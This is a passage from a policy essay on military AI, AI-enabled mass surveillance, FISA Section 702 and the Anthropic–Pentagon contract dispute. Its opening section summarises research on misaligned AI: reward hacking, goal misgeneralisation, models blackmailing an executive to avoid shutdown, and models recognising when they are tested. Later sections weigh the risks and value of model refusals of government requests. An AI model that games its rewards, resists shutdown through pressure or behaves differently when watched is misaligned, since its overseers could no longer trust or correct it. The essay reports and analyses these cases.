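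So far the mistakes have been ordinary errors, which a better system would make less often. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) is about misaligned systems, which have learned the wrong goal. A more capable misaligned system might be worse, because it would be better at finding the wrong targets. It might also pass every test if the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same behaviour under test conditions.

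The paper describes two ways this can happen. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people judge it through a camera, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In goal misgeneralisation, the score measures the right thing, but the system learns to pursue something that only coincided with success in training. One AI player was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the player ignored it and kept going right. A targeting system could learn to recognise the muddy fields where tanks stood in its training pictures, rather than the tanks themselves.

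Language models could also be deceptive. In simulated offices, leading models regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Models can also recognize when they are being tested. In some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. A weapon that behaves well only during testing would be very dangerous, and war often creates unfamiliar situations, where hidden problems are most likely to appear.

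CNAS recommends that national security agencies:

- treat alignment as a separate problem from reliability when they buy and test AI;
- build test environments that closely imitate real military systems;
- have "red teams" play a model that is working against its operators, to see whether the safeguards would catch it;
- consider buying from at least two independent developers and using outside evaluators;
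- find ways to verify how developers trained a model without exposing their trade secrets;
- pay for alignment research that companies neglect, and keep experts with security clearances on call.

It also warns agencies against penalising developers whose models reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, because developers might respond by training models to hide such intentions.

This advice is sensible, though most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and the military examples are hypothetical. CNAS acknowledges that the blackmail scenarios were contrived and that little research has looked at military settings. The attack on Hugging Face four months later supported its concern about agents with strong cyber skills. Buying from two developers will help less than it seems if both train on similar data and their models make the same mistakes. The red-team exercise is probably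 the most useful recommendation, because it doesn't require proof that a model is aligned.

### Whether drone swarms could cause a catastrophe

Very large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons might cause a catastrophe on the scale usually discussed in this field, while even hundreds of wrong strikes would not. A million remotely piloted drones in the air at once would need about a million pilots, but a small group could launch a million drones that choose their own targets. At $1,000 each, the drones would cost $1 billion, less than the price of one American destroyer.

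Governments already want large numbers of such weapons. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Under the memo that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command would reach its first operational stage by October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on stopping a weapon than the weapon cost. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year.

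The number of drones a force has is a poor guide to how many people they would kill. Watling and Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI reported in 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. These drones also have short ranges, so someone has to bring them close. If a lorry carries 100 drones, moving a million would take 10,000 lorries, which an enemy would almost certainly notice.

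Jamming is less effective against drones than it used to be, because a drone that guides itself doesn't need a radio link. Some pilots instead control drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in charge but limits the drone's range. Defenders also use nets, guns and cheap interceptor drones. To get counter-drone weapons into use faster, the Pentagon wants legal reviews done within 10 days of receiving the necessary information and will let troops use some systems on interim approval, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

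For now, killing people with drones on a catastrophic scale would require a state, a large supply chain and victims with little defence. A government attacking its own unarmed population would face the fewest obstacles.

A much smaller attack could be more dangerous if it hit nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and used them to destroy or damage bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. People controlled that attack, but autonomy would make such an attack easier to carry out deep inside a country, where the attacker can't rely on a radio link. Russia still had its missiles and submarines, but a country that feared losing its deterrent might strike first, as it might if its missile submarines could be tracked.

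### Whether precision saves civilians

The best argument for military AI is that it could reduce civilian deaths. The White House memorandum claims that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". A weapon that recognises a bus beside its target could abort the strike in the last second, when a remote pilot would react too late. Software doesn't act out of panic or revenge. A guided weapon can also replace a barrage of shells that would have flattened the street.

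The total number of civilian deaths still depends on how often an army strikes. Suppose it carries out 1,000 strikes a year and kills an average of 0.4 civilians in each, or 400 in total. If AI halves the average but makes targets so easy to find that the army carries out 3,000 strikes, the total rises to 600. Supporters could answer that the extra strikes might shorten the war or replace something worse. That is possible, but they would need other evidence, because a low number of deaths per strike doesn't show either.

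Good evidence would start with a record of every target the AI nominated, including those that officers rejected. For each target, it should include what the officer saw, how long the review took, and how many civilian deaths the staff expected. Investigators from outside the unit would then count the actual deaths, since a unit that trusts the same software to assess its strikes may never find its mistakes.

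An army could also introduce the system in some units before others, choosing the order at random, and compare similar missions. It should compare total civilian deaths, civilian deaths per strike and progress in the war. Militaries probably already hold many of the records needed, and an independent body with security clearance could examine them without publishing the targets.

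## Whether AI surveillance removes the limits on a state

An army that finds more targets than its officers can check is short of people rather than information. Intelligence services have had the same problem for much longer. They could record far more phone calls than their staff had time to listen to, and this protected most people.

In an essay for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, Elly Rostoum imagines a linguist at the National Security Agency (NSA) who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. The agency would save someone so rare for its most important targets. If software could follow every dialect at once, the agency wouldn't have to choose between targets, and Rostoum expects the cost of watching one more person to fall almost to zero.

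Some dictatorships got around the shortage by recruiting more people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people.

### From a phone call to a police file

Suppose a woman phones her brother, in a regional dialect, to arrange a lift to a protest. Before the recording is much use to the police, someone has to do five jobs:

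1. Transcribe the call.
2. Translate it into the language the officers work in.
3. Link the two phone numbers to names, addresses, cars and earlier calls.
4. Score the pair by how likely they are to cause trouble.
5. Draft the next step, such as a warrant application or a warning to the woman's employer.

Computers have done parts of the third and fourth jobs for decades, as long as the records were tidy. Language models can attempt all five, and they handle slang, misspellings and records that don't quite match much better. The linking probably matters most, because a year of calls, messages and location records could show who organises the protests, even if one call about a lift shows very little.

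Mistakes carry through from one job to the next. If each of the five jobs is done correctly 95% of the time, all five are done correctly only about 77% of the time. The officer at the end may see only a neat file, with no sign that the software mistranscribed a name at the beginning.

### What it would cost to read everyone

AI companies charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a person's messages, emails and transcribed calls come to 15,000 words a day, or 20,000 tokens. Small models have sold for about 10 cents per million tokens of input and larger ones for about $3, so a day's input would cost about 0.2 cents with a small model or 6 cents with a larger one. A human reader would need an hour, which might cost $30.

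| Reader | One person for a day | One person for a year | 330 million people for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $0.002 | $0.73 | $240 million |
| Large model | $0.06 | $22 | $7.2 billion |
| Human | $30 | $10,950 | $3.6 trillion |

Using people instead would take about 41 million readers working eight hours a day, every day of the year. The United States spends over $100 billion a year on intelligence, so the small model would cost about 0.25% of that. An agency could also have the small model read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to the large one, for a total of about $310 million.

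These figures leave out the cost of collecting, transcribing and storing the messages, and of generating the models' written answers. The full cost could be several times higher, but most governments could still afford it, and it would still be far below the $140 per person that Bostrom allowed for wearable cameras.

States now find it harder to get readable copies of private messages than to analyze them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it has nothing readable to give the government. But the company may still know who contacted whom and when, and a government that breaks into either person's phone can read the messages on it.

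### Three million false alarms

A state that can read everyone's messages may still be unable to identify the people it is looking for. Suppose a country of 330 million contains 1,000 terrorists, and an AI system correctly flags 99% of them and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. That accuracy is optimistic, because the system would have few past terrorists to learn from. Even so, it would flag about 3.3 million people who aren't terrorists along with 990 who are.

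- Real targets flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Innocent people flagged: 0.01 × 329,999,000 = about 3.3 million

Only about one flagged person in 3,300 is a terrorist. If a first check took an officer ten hours, checking everyone on the list would keep about 18,000 officers busy for a year. The FBI has fewer special agents than that.

More checks would help a lot if each made its mistakes independently of the others.

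| Checks | Terrorists still on the list | Innocent people still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 3.3 million |
| 2 | 980 | 33,000 |
| 3 | 970 | 330 |

After three checks, about three quarters of the people on the list would be terrorists. AI makes extra checks easy to run, which weakens the old argument that false alarms must overwhelm mass surveillance. But three models analyzing the same messages would tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging the same jokes. An independent check usually needs different evidence, such as an interview or a home search, which people still have to carry out.

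False alarms restrain the police in a democracy because the police have to justify acting on them. A judge shouldn't accept a one in 3,300 chance as grounds for a search, and people wrongly arrested can sue, complain to newspapers and vote. A regime that doesn't mind error could stop all 3.3 million people flagged from boarding a train without explaining why. The mistakes might even help it, since people who can't tell what triggers an alarm will avoid anything that might trigger one.

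A regime may also be looking for dissent, which is much more common than terrorism. If 10% of the population privately dislikes the government, the same system would flag about 33 million critics and three million loyal citizens, so 92% of its alarms would be right. False alarms would therefore give the public almost no protection from a hunt for dissent, although they do limit a hunt for terrorists.

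### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that police AI can restrain a whole population concerns cameras rather than messages. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. In about 28,000 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract in Heilongjiang Province required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

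When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

That makes it hard to tell whether the AI worked, because the places with the most AI are often those that had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for the conditions that went with unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The researchers then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

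One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of protest weather by a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the reduction came from places with more police AI simply being better run.

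These results apply to unrest that the weather helped to cause, so they don't mean that AI prevented a quarter of all protests. The estimate for AI alone is also imprecise, with a 95% range from almost nothing to about half. The police also decided where the AI went, whereas they had no control over the weather. Beraja and colleagues say they don't interpret their findings as showing that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

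The study also provides some evidence on whether rulers could do without people. Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a modest step towards the small staff that Amodei and others fear rulers could rely on.

Repression also helped the companies that supplied the technology for it. Within two years of its first security contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments can therefore buy systems that Chinese police have already paid to develop.

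### Reaching critics abroad

The contracts in the study date from before ChatGPT, and there is much less evidence of what police do with language models. Some of it comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. The same user later asked for help editing a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

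The user's reports described a much larger effort to silence critics in China and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The staff ran AI models themselves, especially Chinese ones, so OpenAI could ban the user's account but could not stop the staff from using those models.

OpenAI's newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes the methods in more detail. The operation's staff reported dissidents' social media accounts with forged evidence so that the platforms would remove them. They also impersonated American immigration officials and pressured critics' relatives, employers and landlords. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, but it found unusual hashtags from the campaign against Takaichi on several platforms from late October 2025. Few people had engaged with the posts.

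Leaving the country has long been one of the main ways to escape a repressive government. AI weakens that protection, because a police officer who speaks only Chinese can now follow an exile's posts in any language and reply to them. But the operation still needed hundreds of people, and AI hadn't made its posts persuasive. In a separate operation that OpenAI studied, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The threats to relatives are probably more effective than the posts, and they depend on police at home who are willing to carry them out.

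### What American law allows

The Pentagon's standard of "any lawful use" protects Americans from AI surveillance only as far as the law does.

Legal limits on surveillance are weakest for data that agencies can buy. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar information from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal data. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that this is entirely legal. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight compared the practice to paying a landlord for access to a tenant's home instead of getting a warrant.

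Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect from American companies the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the whole programme for up to a year, but not the individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. The agencies also get the messages Americans exchange with targets, and the FBI can search for the Americans' messages without a warrant.

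Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it hasn't stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The court reportedly approved the latest order in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

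The Trump administration and some senior Democrats want Congress to renew Section 702 before Democratic majorities take over in January. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House passed a renewal in April but the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. In late November it was still unclear whether Congress would add a renewal to the annual defence bill.

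For now, an agency's options look roughly like this:

| What the agency wants | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A foreigner's emails, from an American company | The surveillance court's yearly approval of the programme |
| An American's emails to that foreigner, already in the database | Approval inside the FBI, if the FBI does the search |
| An American's movements, from a data broker | Money |
| An American's phone calls, by wiretap | A judge's order for that person |

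The FBI ran 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 but only 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). These figures may be too low. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes an undisclosed court ruling that criticised agencies for using filters to pull out Americans' messages without recording this as a search.

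AI could make that problem much worse. The rules and statistics are based on queries, which are searches for a particular American by name, phone number or email address. A model that read the entire database and summarised the suspicious conversations might never search for anyone by name. If that doesn't count as a query, the official number of searches could stay low while software read every American's messages in the database.

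### What the surveillance has produced

The case for Section 702 is that it finds dangerous people whom the government would otherwise miss. House Intelligence Committee Democrats say its targets include spies, terrorists, hackers and people who spread weapons. The government says that more than 60% of the intelligence summary known as the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702. It also says the programme contributed to between 53% and 95% of the FBI's technical reporting on Russia, Iran, China, cyber threats and emerging technology.

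These numbers show that the agencies use Section 702 heavily, but not how many attacks it prevented or how much the agencies could have learned with individual court orders. The lapse doesn't help answer those questions either. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, which is to be expected while the court orders issued before it remain in force.

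Better evidence comes from 2014, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, reviewed two surveillance programmes. It found about 30 cases in which one of them, Section 702, had first revealed unknown terrorists or plots. The other programme collected records of most Americans' phone calls, and the board found no terrorism investigation in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

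Base rates help explain this. Suppose 10,000 people are in contact with known terrorists abroad and 100 of them are dangerous. The same 99% accurate test would flag 99 dangerous people and 99 innocent ones, so half its alarms would be right, compared with one in 3,300 when it screened the whole country. A democracy can get much of AI's security benefit by using it to read the messages of people it already has reason to suspect, and to translate those messages in time to act on them.

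Biological attacks are the hardest case. One person with no known contacts might kill millions, so even a small chance of finding that person would be valuable. But there are very few past attackers to learn from, and thousands of ordinary biologists read the same papers and order the same equipment. The DNA screening that Amodei wants would involve far fewer people and false alarms than reading everyone's email.

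### Why companies can't supply the missing limit

An AI company can refuse to let its model do this work, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted it for mass surveillance. But the refusal covers only that company's product. OpenAI's experience with the Chinese account shows that a model's refusal may achieve little if the user can use other models.

In November the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and more than two dozen other organisations wrote to congressional leaders, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They asked Congress to require agencies to get a court order before searching Section 702 data for Americans' private messages, and to close the data broker loophole. They argue that reform is especially urgent because AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data on a large scale. Their letter says constitutional protections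 "should not depend on who is president", and they should not depend on who runs an AI company either.

Supporters of Section 702 worry that a warrant rule would slow urgent investigations. The courts could probably handle 7,413 searches a year, or about 20 a day, especially if the law made an exception for emergencies. The rule wouldn't help foreigners, because it would cover only searches for Americans.

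It also wouldn't settle what AI may do with data the government already holds. Congress could require a court order before any person or software builds a profile of an American from bought or intercepted data. Agencies could still use AI to read the data an order covered, but they would have to decide whom to investigate before reading it, as they did when linguists were scarce.

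## Whether a company or its model may refuse a government

A supplier's contract can limit what an agency may use AI for, even where the law does not. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove the last two such limits from its terms with Anthropic. The company refused, and the government's response led to two court rulings with opposite results.

### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) gives the most detailed public account of what went wrong.

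In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January Hegseth's acceleration strategy made "any lawful use" a condition of every AI contract.

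An Anthropic executive added to the mistrust by questioning the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Press reports linked the remark to the American raid in Venezuela in January 2026, though Lin's order doesn't name the operation. It is also unclear whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and the Pentagon did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

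On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

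The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

### What Anthropic's terms forbade

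Pentagon officials' account of how much Anthropic's terms ruled out differs from the court record. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts coverage of a CNBC interview, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He said on 20 November that the terms banned "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". A supplier that banned both would be almost useless to a military.

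According to Lin's order, the terms were much looser. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The company's final position barred only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The appeals court that later sided with the Pentagon described the disputed terms similarly, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

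Michael may have been describing Anthropic's earlier terms, because the company gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. But only two were still in dispute by the deadline, and software that helps officers manage a battle doesn't obviously break either if people still approve the attacks. The military also used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

Michael also wrote in March that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence of a broader demand. Still, a commander could reasonably object to having to call a company during an operation.

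The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. These were mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little. The argument was mostly about who sets the limits, because Anthropic didn't want to depend on the government's reading of the law. It had good reason, since agencies can lawfully buy Americans' location records in bulk.

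### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the penalties, according to *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful purposes but also protected limits much like Anthropic's. The published wording barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and with some of its security-cleared staff involved.

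The weapons clause is weaker than it sounds, because Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and the limit changes whenever the policy does. Safeguards that OpenAI runs itself could still restrict the military more in practice than a promise that Anthropic had no way to enforce. Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

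xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February. Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in the spring, with wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but no right to veto a lawful operation. None of the three appears to have kept what Anthropic wanted, a limit that applies even when the government's lawyers say a use is legal.

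### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the laws behind them require different routes. It challenged one in Lin's trial court in San Francisco. The other was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets a company go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

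| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | A person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
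| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin read the statute in her case as a defence against covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on contract terms. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't see what the military asks Claude and can't alter Claude or switch it off once it is running on military systems. A new version has to pass the Pentagon's own tests before the military uses it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press.

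The timing also counted against the government. Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the result. The Pentagon's rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible deal and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She also struck down Hegseth's wider boycott, which the government admitted had no basis in statute.

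Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in case No. 26-1049, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The statute they applied uses the word "manipulate", and they held that a company can do that without intending harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis, says the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates. The judges also noted that Claude had refused some tasks requested by government users. The best-documented refusal in Lin's order occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

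Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She disagreed with her colleagues over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws. A company that is not an adversary may still be able to manipulate its own product. But the courts contradict each other about why Hegseth acted, since he made both designations on the same day in the same dispute. He had offered in his ultimatum to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, which gives the D.C. Circuit's view some support. But he and Trump also publicly attacked the company's "arrogance" and politics, which was unnecessary if the government only wanted a different supplier.

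Lin was probably too confident about testing, though. As CNAS warned, some models can tell when they are being tested, so the Pentagon's checks might miss a behaviour that a developer had deliberately hidden. During the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The risk of hidden behaviour is a serious reason for a military to care about who trains its models, but it applies to every developer, including those that accept all lawful uses.

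### What the rulings allow

Neither court said that the Pentagon has to buy Claude. In an earlier order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lin wrote that the case was about whether the government had broken the law by going further than declining to buy it. Trump's ban would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

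That ban is now unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Some contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning could apply to a logistics firm that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer who hasn't paid.

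On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic said the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. According to Foretek (2026), the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance.

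Courts rarely grant such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The judges had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. The government has said it will appeal Lin's ruling (The Next Web, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*), so either result could still change.

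### Promises on paper and refusals in the model

A company can limit how customers use its model through a contract or by training the model to refuse. Anthropic's two limits were in its contract. If the Pentagon had broken them, Claude might have done the work and Anthropic might never have known.

A model trained to refuse a use can do so even if the company never learns of that use, but its refusals are harder to predict than the limits in a contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and making military operations fail. That danger comes from trained refusals, because a contract clause can't itself shut down a model during a battle. Contract limits and trained refusals are still connected, since a company that objects to a use may train its next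 model to refuse it.

The harm done by refusals depends heavily on how often a model makes a mistake. Suppose the armed forces send a model a million requests a month, ten of which are clearly abusive. If the model refuses nine of those ten and wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of the rest, it refuses about 1,000 requests wrongly and nine correctly each month.

Most wrong refusals would only annoy somebody, who could rephrase the request or ask a colleague. But a refusal could kill a ship's crew if the model was directing the defence against an incoming missile. Much of the work of repression is slower. Officials compile lists of critics, link their records and decide whom to arrest, and a wrong refusal there would delay them by a few hours. It would therefore make sense to train models to refuse much more readily when asked to profile citizens than when asked to defend troops under fire.

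### The case for obedience

Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a defence secretary's budget, but nobody elected Amodei, whose company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Stanciuc reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. People who like Anthropic's two limits may also object to another company's. Its owners might oppose an alliance, or want to protect their sales in a rival country, and train its models to be unhelpful when an ally needs defending.

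Soldiers also need to know what their equipment will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The institute objects when a supplier the military depends on takes the contract and then keeps control over lawful uses. A commander who doesn't know whether software will follow an order has to plan as if it won't, and may gain no advantage from having it.

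This argument is strong against hidden or improvised refusals, but much weaker against a short list of refusals that the company announces before anyone signs a contract. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's two limits, had worked under them for some time and could have chosen another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### The case for refusal

Governments have never had perfectly obedient soldiers. American troops must disobey an order that is clearly illegal. A model that refused to help with a massacre or a coup would preserve some of the protection that officers provided in Moscow in 1991 by disobeying orders.

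"All lawful uses" is a weak safeguard because the government that gives the order is usually also the first to decide whether it is legal. Courts may take months to disagree, as they did in this case. The military's uses of AI are often secret, so the people affected may never know there is anything to challenge.

The developer also knows things about its model that a customer doesn't. Part of Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude would make mistakes. A company that objects on those grounds is no more taking over the army's strategy than an engineer who tells a general that a bridge can't carry tanks, even if the general badly wants to cross.

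But a refusal protects people only if the government can't get the same work done elsewhere. Suppose a supplier has an 80% chance of refusing an order to help crush a peaceful protest. If it is the only supplier, the order fails 80% of the time. If there are four suppliers, each with the same independent chance of refusing, all four refuse only 41% of the time. A government needs only one supplier to agree, and it can choose suppliers that are likely to.

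Competition weakens the complaint about a corporate veto in the same way. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal did little to threaten military operations or to protect Americans. If Claude was irreplaceable, the refusal mattered a great deal for both, and the government had better reason to worry about depending on one company. Someone who considers Anthropic's stand an important check on the state cannot easily deny that it gave the company real power over the state.

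The penalties therefore matter beyond Anthropic, because other suppliers can see what they risk by refusing the government. Anthropic estimated that the penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but it could afford months of litigation in two courts. A small company facing the same threat would probably sign. At Lin's hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

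### Letting Congress decide

A statute would avoid much of this conflict. Elected legislators would set the limits after a public debate. The limits would bind every supplier and agency, so the government couldn't escape them by changing companies. Companies couldn't add their owners' preferences halfway through a war, and officers would know the rules before they planned an operation. To remove a limit, a president would have to persuade Congress rather than threaten a supplier.

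A useful law would need to do at least four things:

- name the forbidden uses directly, such as building profiles of Americans from bought data without a court order, instead of relying on the word "lawful";
- require agencies to keep records of how they use the models, which judges and inspectors with security clearance could read;
- make developers disclose what they have trained a model to refuse, so that the military can test it before relying on it;
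- protect a company that turns down a use from any penalty beyond losing the contract.

Just Security describes § 3252 as a narrow power to protect the military's most sensitive systems, and argues that using it to settle an ideological dispute deserves congressional oversight.

One objection to relying on Congress for limits is that it moves more slowly than the Pentagon, although a Senate panel did approve rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. Congress might also choose badly. A frightened majority could authorise mass surveillance after a terrorist attack, and companies would then have no legal ground for refusing to supply it unless the law protected their right to decline. That right is worth keeping even if Congress writes good limits, because a refusal does little to hinder the government when other suppliers are available.

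A law also has to be enforced, and obedient models would make it easier for a president to break the law. Congress could partly address this by requiring models in government use to refuse what the statute forbids. That requirement would give the refusals democratic authority and apply to every supplier's model.

A model that refuses illegal requests could stop an official who made one openly, but a careful official would lie. If he gave the model a list of peaceful protesters and called them terrorists, it might be unable to detect the lie. Judges and inspectors would still have to check what officials told the model against the facts.

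## Whether rival states can agree on limits

Congress can write rules for the Pentagon but not for the Chinese or Russian armed forces. A general required to keep a person in control of weapons will want to know whether the enemy does the same. Governments have sought shared limits at UN treaty talks in Geneva and in direct talks between the United States and China.

### The treaty that most countries want

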